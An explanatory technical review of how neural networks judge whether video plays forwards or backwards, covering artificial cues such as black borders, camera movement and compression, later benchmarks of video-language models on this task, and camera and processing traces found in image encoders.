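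Wei and colleagues first tried the network on simulated billiards, where they controlled the physics. According to an extended version of the paper, they simulated 15,000 videos in which the balls lost speed through friction, lost speed in collisions, or lost none at all. The network was right on 97% of the videos with friction and 95% of those with damped collisions. Without either, the physics is the same in both directions, so the network could only guess, and it was right on 50%. Without further training, it was right on 85% of 167 real shots from a billiards tournament. It cannot have learned cues from cameras, codecs or editing, because the simulated videos had none.

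### Black borders

For the first two cues, Wei and colleagues used *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), a standard dataset of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 human actions, such as archery and playing with a yo-yo. Every clip is 320 by 240 pixels. A widescreen video fits a frame of this shape only if it is cropped, stretched or given black bars, and Wei and colleagues found bars in about 46% of the clips.

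The bars are not completely black. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the pixel values in a bar range up to about 5 on a scale that normally runs to 255, which they attribute to compression. These faint values change over time in a pattern that looks different when the video is reversed. The optical flow software treats the changes as small movements, which also differ between a forward clip and its reversed copy.

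Wei and colleagues found the bars with a program that took five frames from each video and averaged the colour of every row and column. It counted the outermost rows and columns as part of a bar if they were darker than a set threshold. The researchers then set the flow inside the bars to zero and retrained the network. Accuracy on held-out clips fell from 98% to 90%, which means the network made about five times as many errors.

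They also tested the network trained on the original clips on versions with the bars removed. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 87.9%. Only the clips that had bars changed, so they must account for the whole loss of 10.2 points. These clips make up about 46% of the collection, so accuracy on them must have fallen by roughly 22 points.

But the bars cannot fully explain the original 98% accuracy. Even if the network classified every clip with bars correctly, it must have been right on about 96% of the clips without them. That is suspiciously high, since many everyday movements look much the same in both directions. Either the program missed some bars, or the network used other strong cues.

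Zeroing the flow leaves a blank area that might itself have caused problems, so Wei and colleagues also tried cropping the bars off. The retrained network scored 90.5%, almost the same as with zeroing.

### Camera movement

Wei and colleagues found the next cue by removing the bars, training the network and examining the 1,000 test videos that it classified most confidently. The network's second-to-last layer represents each video as a list of numbers, and they sorted these lists into 20 groups with k-means clustering. This method assigns each list to the nearest of 20 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

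Wei and colleagues then measured the camera movement in each video. For every pair of frames, a program matched points in the background and estimated a homography, a formula that maps one view of a flat surface onto another. It fitted the formula to small random sets of points and kept the version that fit the most points overall, so that a person moving through the picture would not distort the result. The researchers then calculated the average shift and zoom from the homographies.

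Several groups shared a camera movement. In some, the camera tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. A zoom can reveal the direction of time. If the camera zooms in by 1% per frame, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 1 pixel per frame, and in the reversed clip it moves inwards by about the same amount. If people zoom in four times as often as they zoom out, a network that answers "forward" when the picture expands and "reversed" when it shrinks is right on 80% of zooming clips, whatever they show.

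The groups that Wei and colleagues describe involve tilting and zooming, but not panning. The mirrored training clips probably explain this, since mirroring turns a left pan into a right pan but leaves a tilt or a zoom unchanged.

Clustering showed only a correlation. A downward tilt might be common in clips of diving, for example, and the network might be relying on the diver. To test whether it used camera movement, Wei and colleagues removed that movement. For each chunk of 41 frames, a program calculated how to move or rescale each frame to line up with the middle one, then smoothed these corrections over time and applied them.

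About 73% of the UCF101 clips had significant camera movement. The experiment used the 9,600 of 13,300 clips that the program could stabilise well, with the black bars cropped off. On these clips the network was right 88% of the time before stabilisation and 75% afterwards.

The published drops, from 98% to 90% for the bars and from 88% to 75% for the camera, are not directly comparable. The 90% comes from a network retrained on the cleaned clips, whereas the 75% comes from a network trained on the original clips and tested on stabilised ones. The appendix to the extended version allows a fairer comparison:

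| Cue removed | Original clips (%) | Cleaned clips, same network (%) | Cleaned clips, retrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bars, all clips | 98.1 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Camera movement, 9,600 clips | 88.3 | 75.2 | 78.4 |

The middle column shows how much the network relied on the cue, and the last column shows how well it can do when trained without it. With retraining, removing the camera movement lowered performance by 9.9 points instead of the published 13, and removing the bars lowered it by 8.2.

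The second experiment used a different set of clips, so the two losses can't be added together. It left out clips that the program couldn't stabilise, which may well have the strongest camera movement, so the effect on the whole collection could be larger than the table shows. The cues may also overlap. If a clip has both a bar and a zoom, a network that loses one can still get the answer from the other.

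Stabilisation also has a drawback. The network trained on stabilised clips scored only 70.7% on the original clips, almost 8 points less than on stabilised ones. Its training clips had no camera movement, so it probably treated some camera movement as movement in the scene.

### Whether camera movement is an artificial cue

Camera movement can be counted as an artificial cue because it comes from the person filming. A diver falls because of gravity, but nothing in physics makes people zoom in more often than out. Other video collections may also follow different conventions. A fixed security camera doesn't zoom at all, and a film director may end a scene by pulling back. Wei, Lim and colleagues call this cue "cameraman bias" in their paper's poster, *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time (AoT)*.

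But unlike noise in a black bar, camera movement is visible, and people use it too. The paper lists familiarity with camera conventions among the kinds of knowledge the task may require, and gives the train as an example. The train could have been moving in either direction, so a viewer may have little else to go on when judging whether the clip is reversed. If the aim is to find reversed shots in films, these conventions are legitimate evidence.

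Camera movement can also have a physical cause. Someone who films while walking usually walks forwards, which makes the picture expand. Most people would accept a pedestrian walking forwards in front of the camera as evidence from the scene, and it seems arbitrary to reject the same evidence when the pedestrian is holding the camera. Sometimes the camera follows the action, as when it tilts down with a diver. The background then moves up, which indirectly records the dive. Stabilisation preserves this information because it makes the diver fall across a still background.

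Camera movement was clearly a distraction for Pickup and colleagues, who wanted to study the physics of moving objects. Wei and colleagues wanted their network to learn about actions and had good reason to stabilise their clips, since on the published figures the camera accounted for a third of the network's advantage over guessing. Distinguishing visible from invisible cues is still useful, because people can judge whether a filming habit is likely to hold in other videos but can't judge this for faint noise in a black bar that they don't know is there.

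### Why compression depends on the direction of time

The third cue was the inter-frame compression of formats such as H.264. Richter, in *Video Compression Basics*, distinguishes complete frames, which a program can decode without other frames, from predicted frames, which mostly contain differences from earlier ones. To make a predicted frame, the encoder divides the picture into blocks and searches an earlier frame for a block similar to each one. It then stores the displacement between the two blocks and a rounded version of the remaining difference. Motion-JPEG consists only of complete frames, so its compression is the same in both directions of time.

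Prediction can depend on direction. For example, suppose a single pixel brightens steadily from 10 to 14, and the encoder drops any difference smaller than 3.

- True values: 10 11 12 13 14
- Encoded forwards: 10 10 10 13 13
- Encoded backwards, then put back in order: 11 11 14 14 14

When the video is encoded forwards, the pixel lags behind its true value, because each frame copies the previous one until the difference is large enough to store. Encoding it backwards makes the pixel run ahead instead. A network isn't given the true values, so it can't measure these errors directly. It would have to detect them from other signs, such as a sudden correction at the next complete frame after a series of small errors.

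When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, most online videos used H.264, which can also predict a frame from both earlier and later frames. This makes the compressed video less asymmetric in time, but not necessarily symmetric.

This copying probably also explains the asymmetric pattern in the black bars. A bar hardly changes, so the encoder can copy its small errors from frame to frame until a complete frame replaces them. If this explanation is right, the black-bar cue is also a trace of inter-frame compression, and the bars have no image detail to hide it.

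### The test with H.264

Wei and colleagues could not remove this cue from UCF101 because compression cannot be undone, so they looked for videos that had never gone through an inter-frame codec. They searched Vimeo, which hosts many professional videos in their original formats, for terms such as "mjpeg" and "prores", then checked the format of each file. This gave them 16,900 shots from 3,500 videos, all either uncompressed or compressed one frame at a time.

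They first removed black bars and chose shots that they could stabilise. Then they made two more versions of the collection with H.264. For one they encoded the shots in the normal direction, and for the other they encoded them backwards. The three versions show the same scenes and differ only in their compression. Wei and colleagues trained a network on each version and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on original (%) | Tested on H.264, forwards (%) | Tested on H.264, backwards (%) |
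|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| H.264, forwards | 58.1 | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| H.264, backwards | 58.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

All nine results lie between 58.1% and 59.1%. The second row is the most revealing, because a network that had learned to use traces of forward encoding should do badly on shots encoded backwards, where the same traces point to the wrong answer. If those traces had determined the answer for 5% of the shots, accuracy should have dropped by about 5 points, but it dropped by 0.1.

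With about 5,000 test shots, each result is uncertain by roughly 0.7 percentage points, and by more if the network tends to get shots from the same video all right or all wrong. The test could therefore have missed a trace that decided the answer for 1% of the shots, but probably not one that decided it for 5%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that H.264 adds no significant cue for their network, and that researchers can build very large collections from online videos without worrying about it. This conclusion mattered because videos without inter-frame compression are rare. The team later prepared much larger collections by removing only the black borders and the camera movement.

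### How far the H.264 result extends

The conclusion holds for the network that Wei and colleagues tested, but it may not apply to networks with different inputs. Optical flow records movement and discards most other detail, so the network cannot detect a compression trace that changes a texture without appearing to move it. The network also received only 0.4 seconds of flow at a time. H.264 encoders often leave several seconds between complete frames, and most of these short inputs would then contain no sudden correction.

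The accuracy of about 59% is a further reason for caution. The network detected only weak evidence of direction even in shots without inter-frame compression, and a network that has trouble learning obvious movements may also fail to learn a subtle trace. An easy cue, however, would probably have raised such a low accuracy. The networks trained on H.264 scored no better than the one trained on the originals, which is evidence against an easy cue but only weak evidence against a subtle one.

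Wei and colleagues had also removed the black bars before this test. If compression caused the asymmetric noise in the bars, the part of the picture where its traces were easiest to detect was already gone. Their two findings are compatible, but together they support only the narrower claim that H.264 adds no usable cue to optical flow once the bars are removed.

They also did not test the codec used for UCF101. Soomro and colleagues downloaded their clips from YouTube, which had already compressed them, and saved them with DivX, software based on the older MPEG-4 Part 2 standard. UCF101 clips went through at least two rounds of compression, while the Vimeo shots in the experiment went through one round with a different inter-frame codec. Some of the remaining 78.4% accuracy on stabilised UCF101 clips could therefore come from compression. Encoding the Vimeo shots with DivX in both directions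 would have tested this.

### Networks that take in pixels

A network that takes frames as input has access to traces that optical flow leaves out. Wei and colleagues also trained networks on pixels and on frame differences, but they reported the H.264 test only for flow.

Later work on other video tasks treats compression as a real risk. *SpeedNet* (2020) trained a network to tell normal clips from ones that a program had sped up by leaving out frames. In this task, the spacing of complete frames is another compression trace the network could use. If a file has a complete frame at every twelfth position and the program drops every other frame, the complete frames can end up six positions apart. The program resized the frames, partly because the blur this causes can reduce the slight flicker that MPEG or JPEG compression adds to pixel values. It also varied the normal speed between 1 and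 1.2 times and the higher speed between 1.7 and 2.2 times to make the exact speed less predictable.

*No More Shortcuts* (2023) lists codec artefacts as a known shortcut in video tasks. Its network takes in individual frames and must find the ones that are out of order and estimate how many frames the training program skipped at each point. The program distorts each frame separately, which makes small differences between neighbouring frames less reliable. According to the paper, this prevents a shortcut and considerably improves the features for other tasks. But separate distortion also adds variety and disrupts all kinds of low-level matching between frames, so the improvement doesn't measure how much harm compression did.

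More direct evidence comes from the task of synchronising a video's sound with its picture. Networks trained to do this can detect traces of certain common audio and video codecs, including MPEG-4 Part 2, the standard behind DivX. Its complete frames come at strictly regular positions, so a network can use them to tell the time without understanding the picture. This doesn't overturn the H.264 result, because synchronising sound and picture is a different problem from telling forward from reversed video. But it does mean that the result for flow may not hold for pixels or for other codecs.

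How a program selects frames also determines which cues are available. *Video Time* (2018) compared several networks on forward and reversed clips, and the best reached 79.4% on UCF101 and 83.3% on Pickup and colleagues' clips. The program sampled frames from the whole video, and widely spaced frames reveal little about flicker from one frame to the next. This may be one reason why the network scored so far below the 98% that Wei and colleagues measured on their original UCF101 clips. A zoom is still visible in widely spaced frames because the picture is larger at the end than at the beginning. The paper concludes that ordinary videos like those in UCF101 contain a signal of the direction of time. They do, but researchers can't tell from accuracy on this collection how much of the signal comes from the actions unless they also control for the way people filmed them.

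## Telling the direction of time after the artificial cues are removed

On UCF101 clips without black bars or camera movement, Wei and colleagues' network could still tell forward from reversed video 75% of the time. They hoped this accuracy came from the scene, such as falling water or the way people walk. Accuracy on cleaned clips can't prove that, because cleaning only removes the cues somebody has noticed. Better evidence comes from tests where the network had no artificial cue to learn, or where such a cue would have led to the wrong answer.

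### Billiards without a camera

The simulated billiards games contained no artificial cues. Wei and colleagues estimated the friction and the energy lost in collisions from real tournament videos. The network was right at least 95% of the time when the simulation included friction or energy loss in collisions, and 50% of the time when it included neither.

The 50% result is a check on the experiment itself. When the balls lose no energy, their motion doesn't reveal the direction of time, so accuracy above 50% would have suggested that some step of the experiment did, such as the way the program reversed the clips or the software that measured the movement. Lin and colleagues used pictures of random noise for the same kind of check.

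The 50% accuracy is also slightly surprising. A game that starts with one moving ball and two resting ones has a direction in time even without friction, because the collisions spread the movement to more balls. Either the simulated games didn't start this way, or the network couldn't use that cue.

The network averaged 81% across all three groups, and a perfect network could have reached only 83%. So an accuracy of about 80% can be close to the maximum if enough clips look the same in both directions, but nobody knows the maximum for real videos.

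The same network scored 85% on real tournament shots. Wei and colleagues had first warped the frames to look as if filmed from directly above the table, because a ball rolling towards an ordinary camera appears to speed up. Real balls always lose energy so, going by the simulation, the expected score was about 95%. The 10-point gap probably reflects differences between real and simulated movement.

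### What cleaning cost, and what was left

Wei and colleagues prepared two collections of ordinary videos by removing black bars and stabilising the footage. They kept 147,000 of about 1.7 million Flickr videos, or 9%. From Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips showing 400 kinds of human action, they kept 58,000 of 266,000, or 22%.

The remaining clips are not a random sample, because stabilisation needs a background that the program can follow from frame to frame. Clips filmed while running, or filled entirely by moving water, were probably more likely to be dropped, so the results apply to calmer videos than those people usually upload.

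Wei and colleagues trained one network on each collection and tested both networks on both collections. They also used 165 of Pickup and colleagues' hand-picked clips, and asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 20-frame clips, the same length as the network's input.

| Test clips | Network trained on Flickr (%) | Network trained on Kinetics (%) | Pickup and colleagues' method (%) | People (%) |
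|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 81 | 73 | 62 | 81 |
| Kinetics | 71 | 79 | 59 | 83 |
| Hand-picked | 83 | 79 | 82 | 93 |

A network does 8 points worse on either large collection if it was trained on the other one instead, but it keeps almost three quarters of the advantage over guessing.

Leftover artificial cues could explain the loss if Flickr users film or edit in ways that leave traces after the cleaning, and Kinetics videos lack those traces. The difference in content could also explain it. The Flickr videos include natural scenes, while Kinetics shows only human actions, and a network trained on actions such as shredding paper may not have learned much about how waterfalls move. Testing both networks on a kind of scene found in both collections, such as people walking, would help to separate the two explanations. If the loss remained, leftover cues would be the more likely cause.

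The accuracy that carries over may not come entirely from the scene either. Both collections consist of compressed online videos, and amateurs probably hold their cameras in much the same way in both. A cue that the collections share would help a network on either one.

The networks match people only on the kind of video they trained on. They are 8 to 12 points behind on the other large collection and 10 to 14 points behind on the hand-picked clips, where the movement usually makes the direction clear. This suggests that the networks are worse than people at using obvious movements and make up for it with something specific to their training collection, which could be subtle but real movement or a cue that people can't see.

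In their H.264 test, Wei and colleagues' network scored only 59% on the cleaned Vimeo shots, but it scored 79% on Flickr with the same amount of input, 10 frames in two groups. This gap is harder to explain. The Vimeo collection was smaller, at 16,900 shots, but size can't be the whole reason, because 9,600 UCF101 clips were enough for 75% on stabilised video. Professional footage may contain fewer movements that reveal the direction of time. The Flickr and UCF101 videos may also contain a cue that the Vimeo shots lack, although adding H.264 compression to the Vimeo shots did not supply it. If people also scored about 59% on the Vimeo shots, the content would be the obvious explanation, but Wei and colleagues did not test people on them.

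Accuracy also depends a great deal on the network's design. When the network received the 20 frames as a single group instead of two groups of 10, its accuracy on Flickr fell from 81% to 62%. The clips were the same, so a low score doesn't show that a collection contains little evidence of the direction of time.

Heat maps give some evidence that the network used the scene. On Flickr, it was confident about falling water and people walking. On Kinetics, it was confident about crawling babies and shredded paper but unsure about people playing the ukulele, which looks much the same forwards and backwards. Wei and colleagues show only a few examples, so we can't tell from the maps how much of the network's accuracy depends on the scene.

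### Shots that film-makers reversed

Film-makers sometimes shoot an action and show it backwards, for effect or because the real order would be dangerous or difficult to film. Wei and colleagues used fans' lists of such shots on IMDb's trivia pages to collect 67 clips from 25 films, including *Mary Poppins* and *Pulp Fiction*. The network trained on Flickr recognised 76% of them as reversed, and the one trained on Kinetics 72%. People recognised 80%, and Pickup and colleagues' method 58%.

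A network that relied on traces of compression would have wrongly classified these clips as forward. During training, a program reversed videos that were already compressed, so any trace of the compression order ran backwards in the reversed copies. A film-maker reverses a shot before the finished film is compressed, so any traces run in the order the audience sees the frames.

Camera movement is harder to rule out as a cue. Reversing a shot also reverses its zooms and tilts, so a network that had learned how people usually move the camera could still use that to tell the direction of time.

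The set is small, and 76%, 72% and 80% correspond to about 51, 48 and 54 clips. Every clip is reversed, so a network that tended to label film clips "reversed" would have scored well without recognising the direction of time. A test on ordinary shots from the same films would have exposed this tendency, but the main paper doesn't report one.

### Transfer to action recognition

Wei and colleagues also reused the network to name the 101 actions in UCF101. They report an accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 85.7% for a network first trained on ImageNet. However, the 85.7% comes from earlier work with a somewhat different network. The table gives the results for their own network with different kinds of first training:

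| First training | Only the last layer retrained (%) | All layers retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet labels | 47.9 | 84.1 |
| Direction of time, UCF101 | 58.6 | 86.3 |
| Direction of time, Flickr | 57.2 | 84.1 |
| Direction of time, Kinetics | 55.3 | 79.4 |

In this like-for-like comparison, first training a network to tell the direction of time on UCF101 beats training it on ImageNet by 2.2 points. With all layers retrained, the Flickr network equals the ImageNet network, and the Kinetics network does no better than one that started from random weights. These results don't support Wei and colleagues' claim that first training on any of the three collections beats ImageNet, whichever layers they retrain.

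The results with only the last layer retrained are more convincing, because the rest of the network keeps what it learned from the direction task. All three networks score 17 to 21 points above the random network's 38.0%, which is a fair baseline, and that improvement would be hard to explain if they had learned only filming habits. They also beat ImageNet pretraining by at least 7 points, but this comparison is weaker because ImageNet consists of still photographs and the networks take optical flow as input.

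These results do not show that cleaning improved what the network learned. For UCF101, Wei and colleagues pre-trained only on clips that had no bars and could be stabilised, and they did not report a comparison with pre-training on uncleaned videos. Noroozi and Favaro measured how detection changed when they left out a precaution in the jigsaw task. An equivalent test for video would be to pre-train one network on the 9,600 UCF101 clips as they are and another on the cleaned versions, then compare how well each learns to name actions. Cleaning might not give better results on larger collections, because it discarded 91% of the Flickr videos.

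### Video-language models tested as they are

Recent tests of whether a network can tell the direction of time mostly use video-language models, which answer written questions about a video. Their encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, a projector converts these lists into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, a benchmark built from an earlier experiment in which ten people judged the direction of 360 three-second clips, each played forwards and backwards. Matta and colleagues left out 148 clips of back-and-forth movement, which people found difficult. The other 212 show movements such as falling, exploding, walking forwards, cutting things up and putting things together.

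People judged 89.2% of the resulting 424 videos correctly. The best model without special instructions was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 60.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61.1% when set to reason only briefly. GPT-5 scored 56.1% at its default setting, and most openly available models scored about 50%. These commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Most models tended to answer "forward", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the videos. People have a weaker form of the same tendency. In the original experiment, they were wrong on 39% of reversed clips but only 9% of forward ones. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), models shown a reversed time-lapse of a building going up, which looks like a demolition, answered that the building was "being constructed". In *ArrowGEV* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL still located events such as "opening a door" in reversed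 clips, where the door closes.

A model's strong preference for one answer can hide some ability to tell forward clips from reversed ones. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) avoids this by joining a clip and its reversed copy, with two seconds of black in between, and asking which part is reversed. The model can compare the two directly, and a preference for answering "forward" does not help it. The paper's benchmark, AoTBench, includes 144 such questions about Wei and colleagues' film clips and 500 about clips from UCF101.

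The models did no better, with GPT-4o scoring 52.8% on the film clips and 54.0% on UCF101. Nearly all the open models gave the same answer for every video, which yields exactly 50.0% on the film clips and 51.6% on UCF101.

Neither paper describes any control for black bars, camera movement or compression. This matters little for low scores, because an artificial cue could have raised them but would hardly explain why they are so low. A model that has never trained on labelled reversed clips has also had little chance to learn that a certain flicker means "reversed". GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% with four frames a second and 60.6% with all thirty, whereas the full frame rate should have helped more if the model had been using flicker between neighbouring frames. It may still have used camera operators' visible habits, such as zooming, so even its small advantage over guessing may not come from physics.

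These models can do well on other video tests without knowing the direction of time. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos, the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 78.3% on normal videos and 77.3% on reversed ones. Xue and colleagues suggest one reason is that models can answer most of the test's questions from what appears in the frames, whatever their order.

### Models trained on reversed clips

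Once researchers train a model on labelled reversed clips, the missing controls matter much more, because the model can now learn whatever distinguishes them. Matta and colleagues tried this with up to 5,000 examples, but their two open models stayed near 50%, so they had learned neither the direction of time nor a cue that stood in for it. Later training methods worked much better:

| Model and test | Before (%) | After (%) |
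|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, AoTBench film clips | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, AoTBench UCF101 clips | 51.6 | 72.6 |
| InternVideo2 with Mistral, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH | 48.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVideo2 with Qwen2.5, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH | 50.7 | 98.1 |

The first two rows come from Xue and colleagues, who rewarded models for correct answers about direction and, in other tasks, for describing a clip differently when it ran backwards. Their direction task used 1,100 videos from UCF101, the collection in which Wei and colleagues had found the black bars and the camera movement. Xue and colleagues don't say whether they removed either cue from the training videos, so the 72.6% on other UCF101 clips may partly depend on them.

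The score on the film clips makes it unlikely that compression noise explains most of the gain. A model that had learned such noise from UCF101 would tend to choose the wrong half of a film question, yet Qwen2-VL was only 3.5 points worse on the film clips. Filming habits could still explain the gain, since they can carry over from amateur videos to films. The gain also varied widely between models, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL reached only 51.4% on the film clips after the same training.

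The last two rows, which include the newest and highest score, 98.1%, come from *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked which part of a video-language model loses the direction of time. To test encoders separately, they froze the encoders and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the output. The training clips came from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling everyday objects. A program reversed half of the clips.

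On AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, probes on two versions of V-JEPA, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, scored 85.0% and 88.8%. A probe on the image encoder DINOv2 scored 50.0%. But as the paper describes it, the probe ignores the order of the encoder's output. DINOv2 processes every frame separately, so a clip and its reversed copy produce the same numbers in a different order. The probe can't tell them apart, so DINOv2's score follows from the design of the test.

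InternVideo2, another video encoder, scored 81.1% before its makers trained it to match videos with text, and 49.5% afterwards. The usual projector also lost information about the direction of time. When Han and colleagues combined the earlier version of the encoder with a simpler projector that kept the frames in order, the complete model reached 95.1% after training only on Something-Something clips.

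To reach 98.1%, Han and colleagues added 170,000 training clips from Moments in Time, which is also the source of the benchmark's clips. They don't mention keeping their training clips separate from the test clips, as Matta and colleagues did. Any overlap may not have raised the score much. With Mistral as the language model, the score was 94.8% with the added clips and 95.1% without them, though the 95.1% only apparently came from Mistral. The comparison is rough because the other training data also differed.

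An accuracy of 98.1% means the model made 8 mistakes in 424 videos, while people made about 46. The model may be better at noticing movement, and training on equal numbers of forward and reversed clips removes the preference for "forward" that misleads people. But Wei and colleagues' network also scored 98% on UCF101 before they removed the black bars. Researchers should check for artificial cues when a model does much better than people on clips they sometimes find ambiguous, but Han and colleagues describe no such check.

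Two of their results support the view that the model uses the scene rather than artificial cues. The 95.1% comes from training on one collection and testing on another, so any cue behind it would have to occur in both. The training also raised accuracy on questions about the direction of movement by up to 6.0 points, and the score on TVBench, a broader test of understanding events in time, by up to 1.3 points. A compression trace would hardly help with such questions. Part of the gain may come from training on more videos, however. Training on the same clips with questions on another subject would have tested this.

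Compression remains a possible cue because these models take pixels rather than optical flow as input. *Sparse in Space and Time* (2022) trained a small network on Wei and colleagues' Vimeo videos to predict how far into a video a clip begins, and used it to detect the codec traces that can spoil sound synchronisation. Han and colleagues' model receives 16 frames spread over each clip, so it misses most flicker between neighbouring frames, but slower changes and camera movement remain. Re-encoding the test clips backwards, as Wei and colleagues did with H.264, would show whether the 98.1% depends on compression, and stabilising them would show whether it depends on camera movement.

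Other tests of encoders have the same limitation. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared the outputs of five video encoders for normal and reversed clips. The V-JEPA models' outputs differed most and VideoPrism's least. This agrees with Han and colleagues' probes, but a large difference doesn't show whether an encoder responds to events in the scene, such as a falling cup, or to camera effects, such as a zoom.

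*YoCausal* (2026) tests video generators by measuring how much harder a reversed clip is for them to predict than the original. It takes this difference for videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, and subtracts the difference for videos without one, such as a car driving along. The subtraction cancels any artificial cue that affects both groups equally, even if nobody has identified it. But if people zoom in on breaking vases more often than on passing cars, a generator that relies on the zoom could still appear to understand cause and effect.

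## Camera and processing traces in current image encoders

Lens traces directly helped Doersch and colleagues' network with its task of locating patches. Most of today's image encoders learn from captions, labels or distorted copies of pictures, and none of these tasks requires working out where a patch came from or which way a video is playing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 such encoders and found that many still carry information about the camera and how the file was later processed.

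### CLIP-style training and probes

The strongest traces were in encoders trained in the style of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. This training uses pictures from the web together with their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each caption. At every step, the program takes *N* pictures with their captions and compares each picture with each caption by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the result for picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss for picture *i* is

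−log [ exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/*τ*) ]

where *τ* is a small constant. The fraction is the probability given to the right caption out of *N*, so the loss is small when a picture's own caption scores far above the others. A second term does the same in the other direction, finding the right picture for each caption.

Captions rarely mention the camera, but the traces it leaves in an image can still help identify the right caption. If photographers usually shoot football matches with long telephoto lenses, signs of such a lens make a caption about football more likely.

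Ramos and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of trained encoders to find out what information it contains. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the encoder's output values. It can't extract much by itself, so if it beats chance on new pictures, the information must be easily accessible in the output. That information may not affect a program that uses the same output to recognise objects.

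### Which traces a probe can read

The researchers made their own labels for processing traces by processing photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, each with a randomly chosen setting. The table shows how well probes on encoders trained with captions identified the settings used on the ImageNet photographs.

| Trace | Possible settings | Chance (%) | Best encoders (%) |
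|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7 | over 80 |
| Sharpening | None, or one of two strengths | 33.3 | over 80 |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double | 33.3 | over 80 |
| Interpolation | Four formulas for calculating new pixels when resizing | 25 | well above chance |

The researchers could not add a camera's traces to existing photographs in the same way, so they collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif data, the record a camera writes into the file. They tested eight properties, including the camera's make and model, exposure time, aperture and focal length.

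A probe could guess many of these from the content, because people photograph birds with long lenses and need long exposures at night. The researchers therefore used no more than ten pictures per photographer per month and put no photographer in both the training and test sets. They also blacked out the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border from which the encoders could no longer identify ImageNet's objects.

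Probes on every caption-trained encoder identified the correct camera make out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%, compared with 11.1% by chance. Some encoders trained on labels stayed below 20%, and none trained on images alone passed 30%. But encoders trained on images alone did best on some of the other properties.

In the conference version of the study, Ramos and colleagues reported a larger difference between encoders, with those trained on images alone recovering much less about the camera. For the revised version, they cropped the pictures in the same way for all encoders and applied the mask after cropping. Cropping a picture that was already masked would have removed some of the border that the mask left visible, so part of the original difference may have come from how they prepared the pictures.

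The mask also leaves some information about the scene. A dark border suggests a night photograph, and therefore a long exposure or a high ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light), even if it shows no recognisable object. Another test used ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures that other researchers had photographed again under different camera settings. Probes on all three types of encoder predicted the aperture, ISO speed and shutter speed with accuracy well above the 25% chance level. But the settings varied widely, with ISO speeds from 200 to 12,800, so some of the differences may have been plainly visible.

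### Captions, labels or images alone

Of the 47 encoders, 24 were trained with captions, 11 on ImageNet's labels and 12, including DINOv2, on images alone. Processing traces were most readable in the caption-trained encoders and generally least readable in those trained on images alone. They were also easy to read in some label-trained encoders, mostly ones with a convolutional design called ConvNeXt.

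Ramos and colleagues also checked whether encoders produce similar outputs for photographs from the same type of camera, either smartphone or non-smartphone. For each unmasked Flickr photograph, they found the ten with the most similar outputs and counted how many came from the same type of camera. The share was between 59% and 70% for caption-trained encoders and at most 58.3% for the others. Some of this similarity may come from content, since people use phones and other cameras for different subjects.

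The researchers attribute the difference between image-only and CLIP-style encoders mainly to the distortions used in training. Image-only training usually includes random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, which disturb the faint traces, while CLIP-style training usually doesn't. To test this, they trained CLIP models on about 15 million pictures with and without these distortions. The distortions made processing traces much harder to read but had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera traces.

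Two results don't fit this explanation well. SigLIP, a caption-trained model, carries less information about JPEG settings than other caption-trained models, although it was also trained without heavy distortions. The label-trained ConvNeXt encoders carry more traces than most other label-trained encoders, including a group of ViTs trained on the same edition of ImageNet. The ConvNeXts may have received more fine detail, because their input images were 384 pixels wide and the ViTs' were 224. The two designs also differ, and the study can't separate the effect of design from that of image size.

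### When a trace agrees or disagrees with the content

To test whether the traces affect judgements about content, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It finds the ten training pictures whose lists of numbers are most similar to the test picture's, and assigns their most common label. They then varied the training pictures' compression so that the compression agreed or conflicted with the correct label.

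One example in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* uses a ConvNeXt encoder trained with captions. The test picture always has a JPEG quality of 75. The paper's web summary gives the JPEG qualities, and the conference version gives the share of correct neighbours.

| Quality of pictures in the same class | Quality of pictures in other classes | Correct neighbours out of ten |
|---|---|---|
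| 75 | 75 | 4 |
| 75 | 95 | 8 |
| 95 | 75 | 2 |

The scenes are the same in all three rows, and people would hardly notice the difference between the two compression qualities. Yet the number of correct neighbours doubles from 4 to 8 when only the right class shares the test picture's compression, and falls to 2 when only the wrong classes share it. With 2 correct neighbours, the classifier can find the right answer only if the other eight are spread over several classes.

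This example uses a single picture and one of the most affected encoders. Across the full test sets, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. Encoders trained with captions were again the most affected, and those trained only on images were the least affected.

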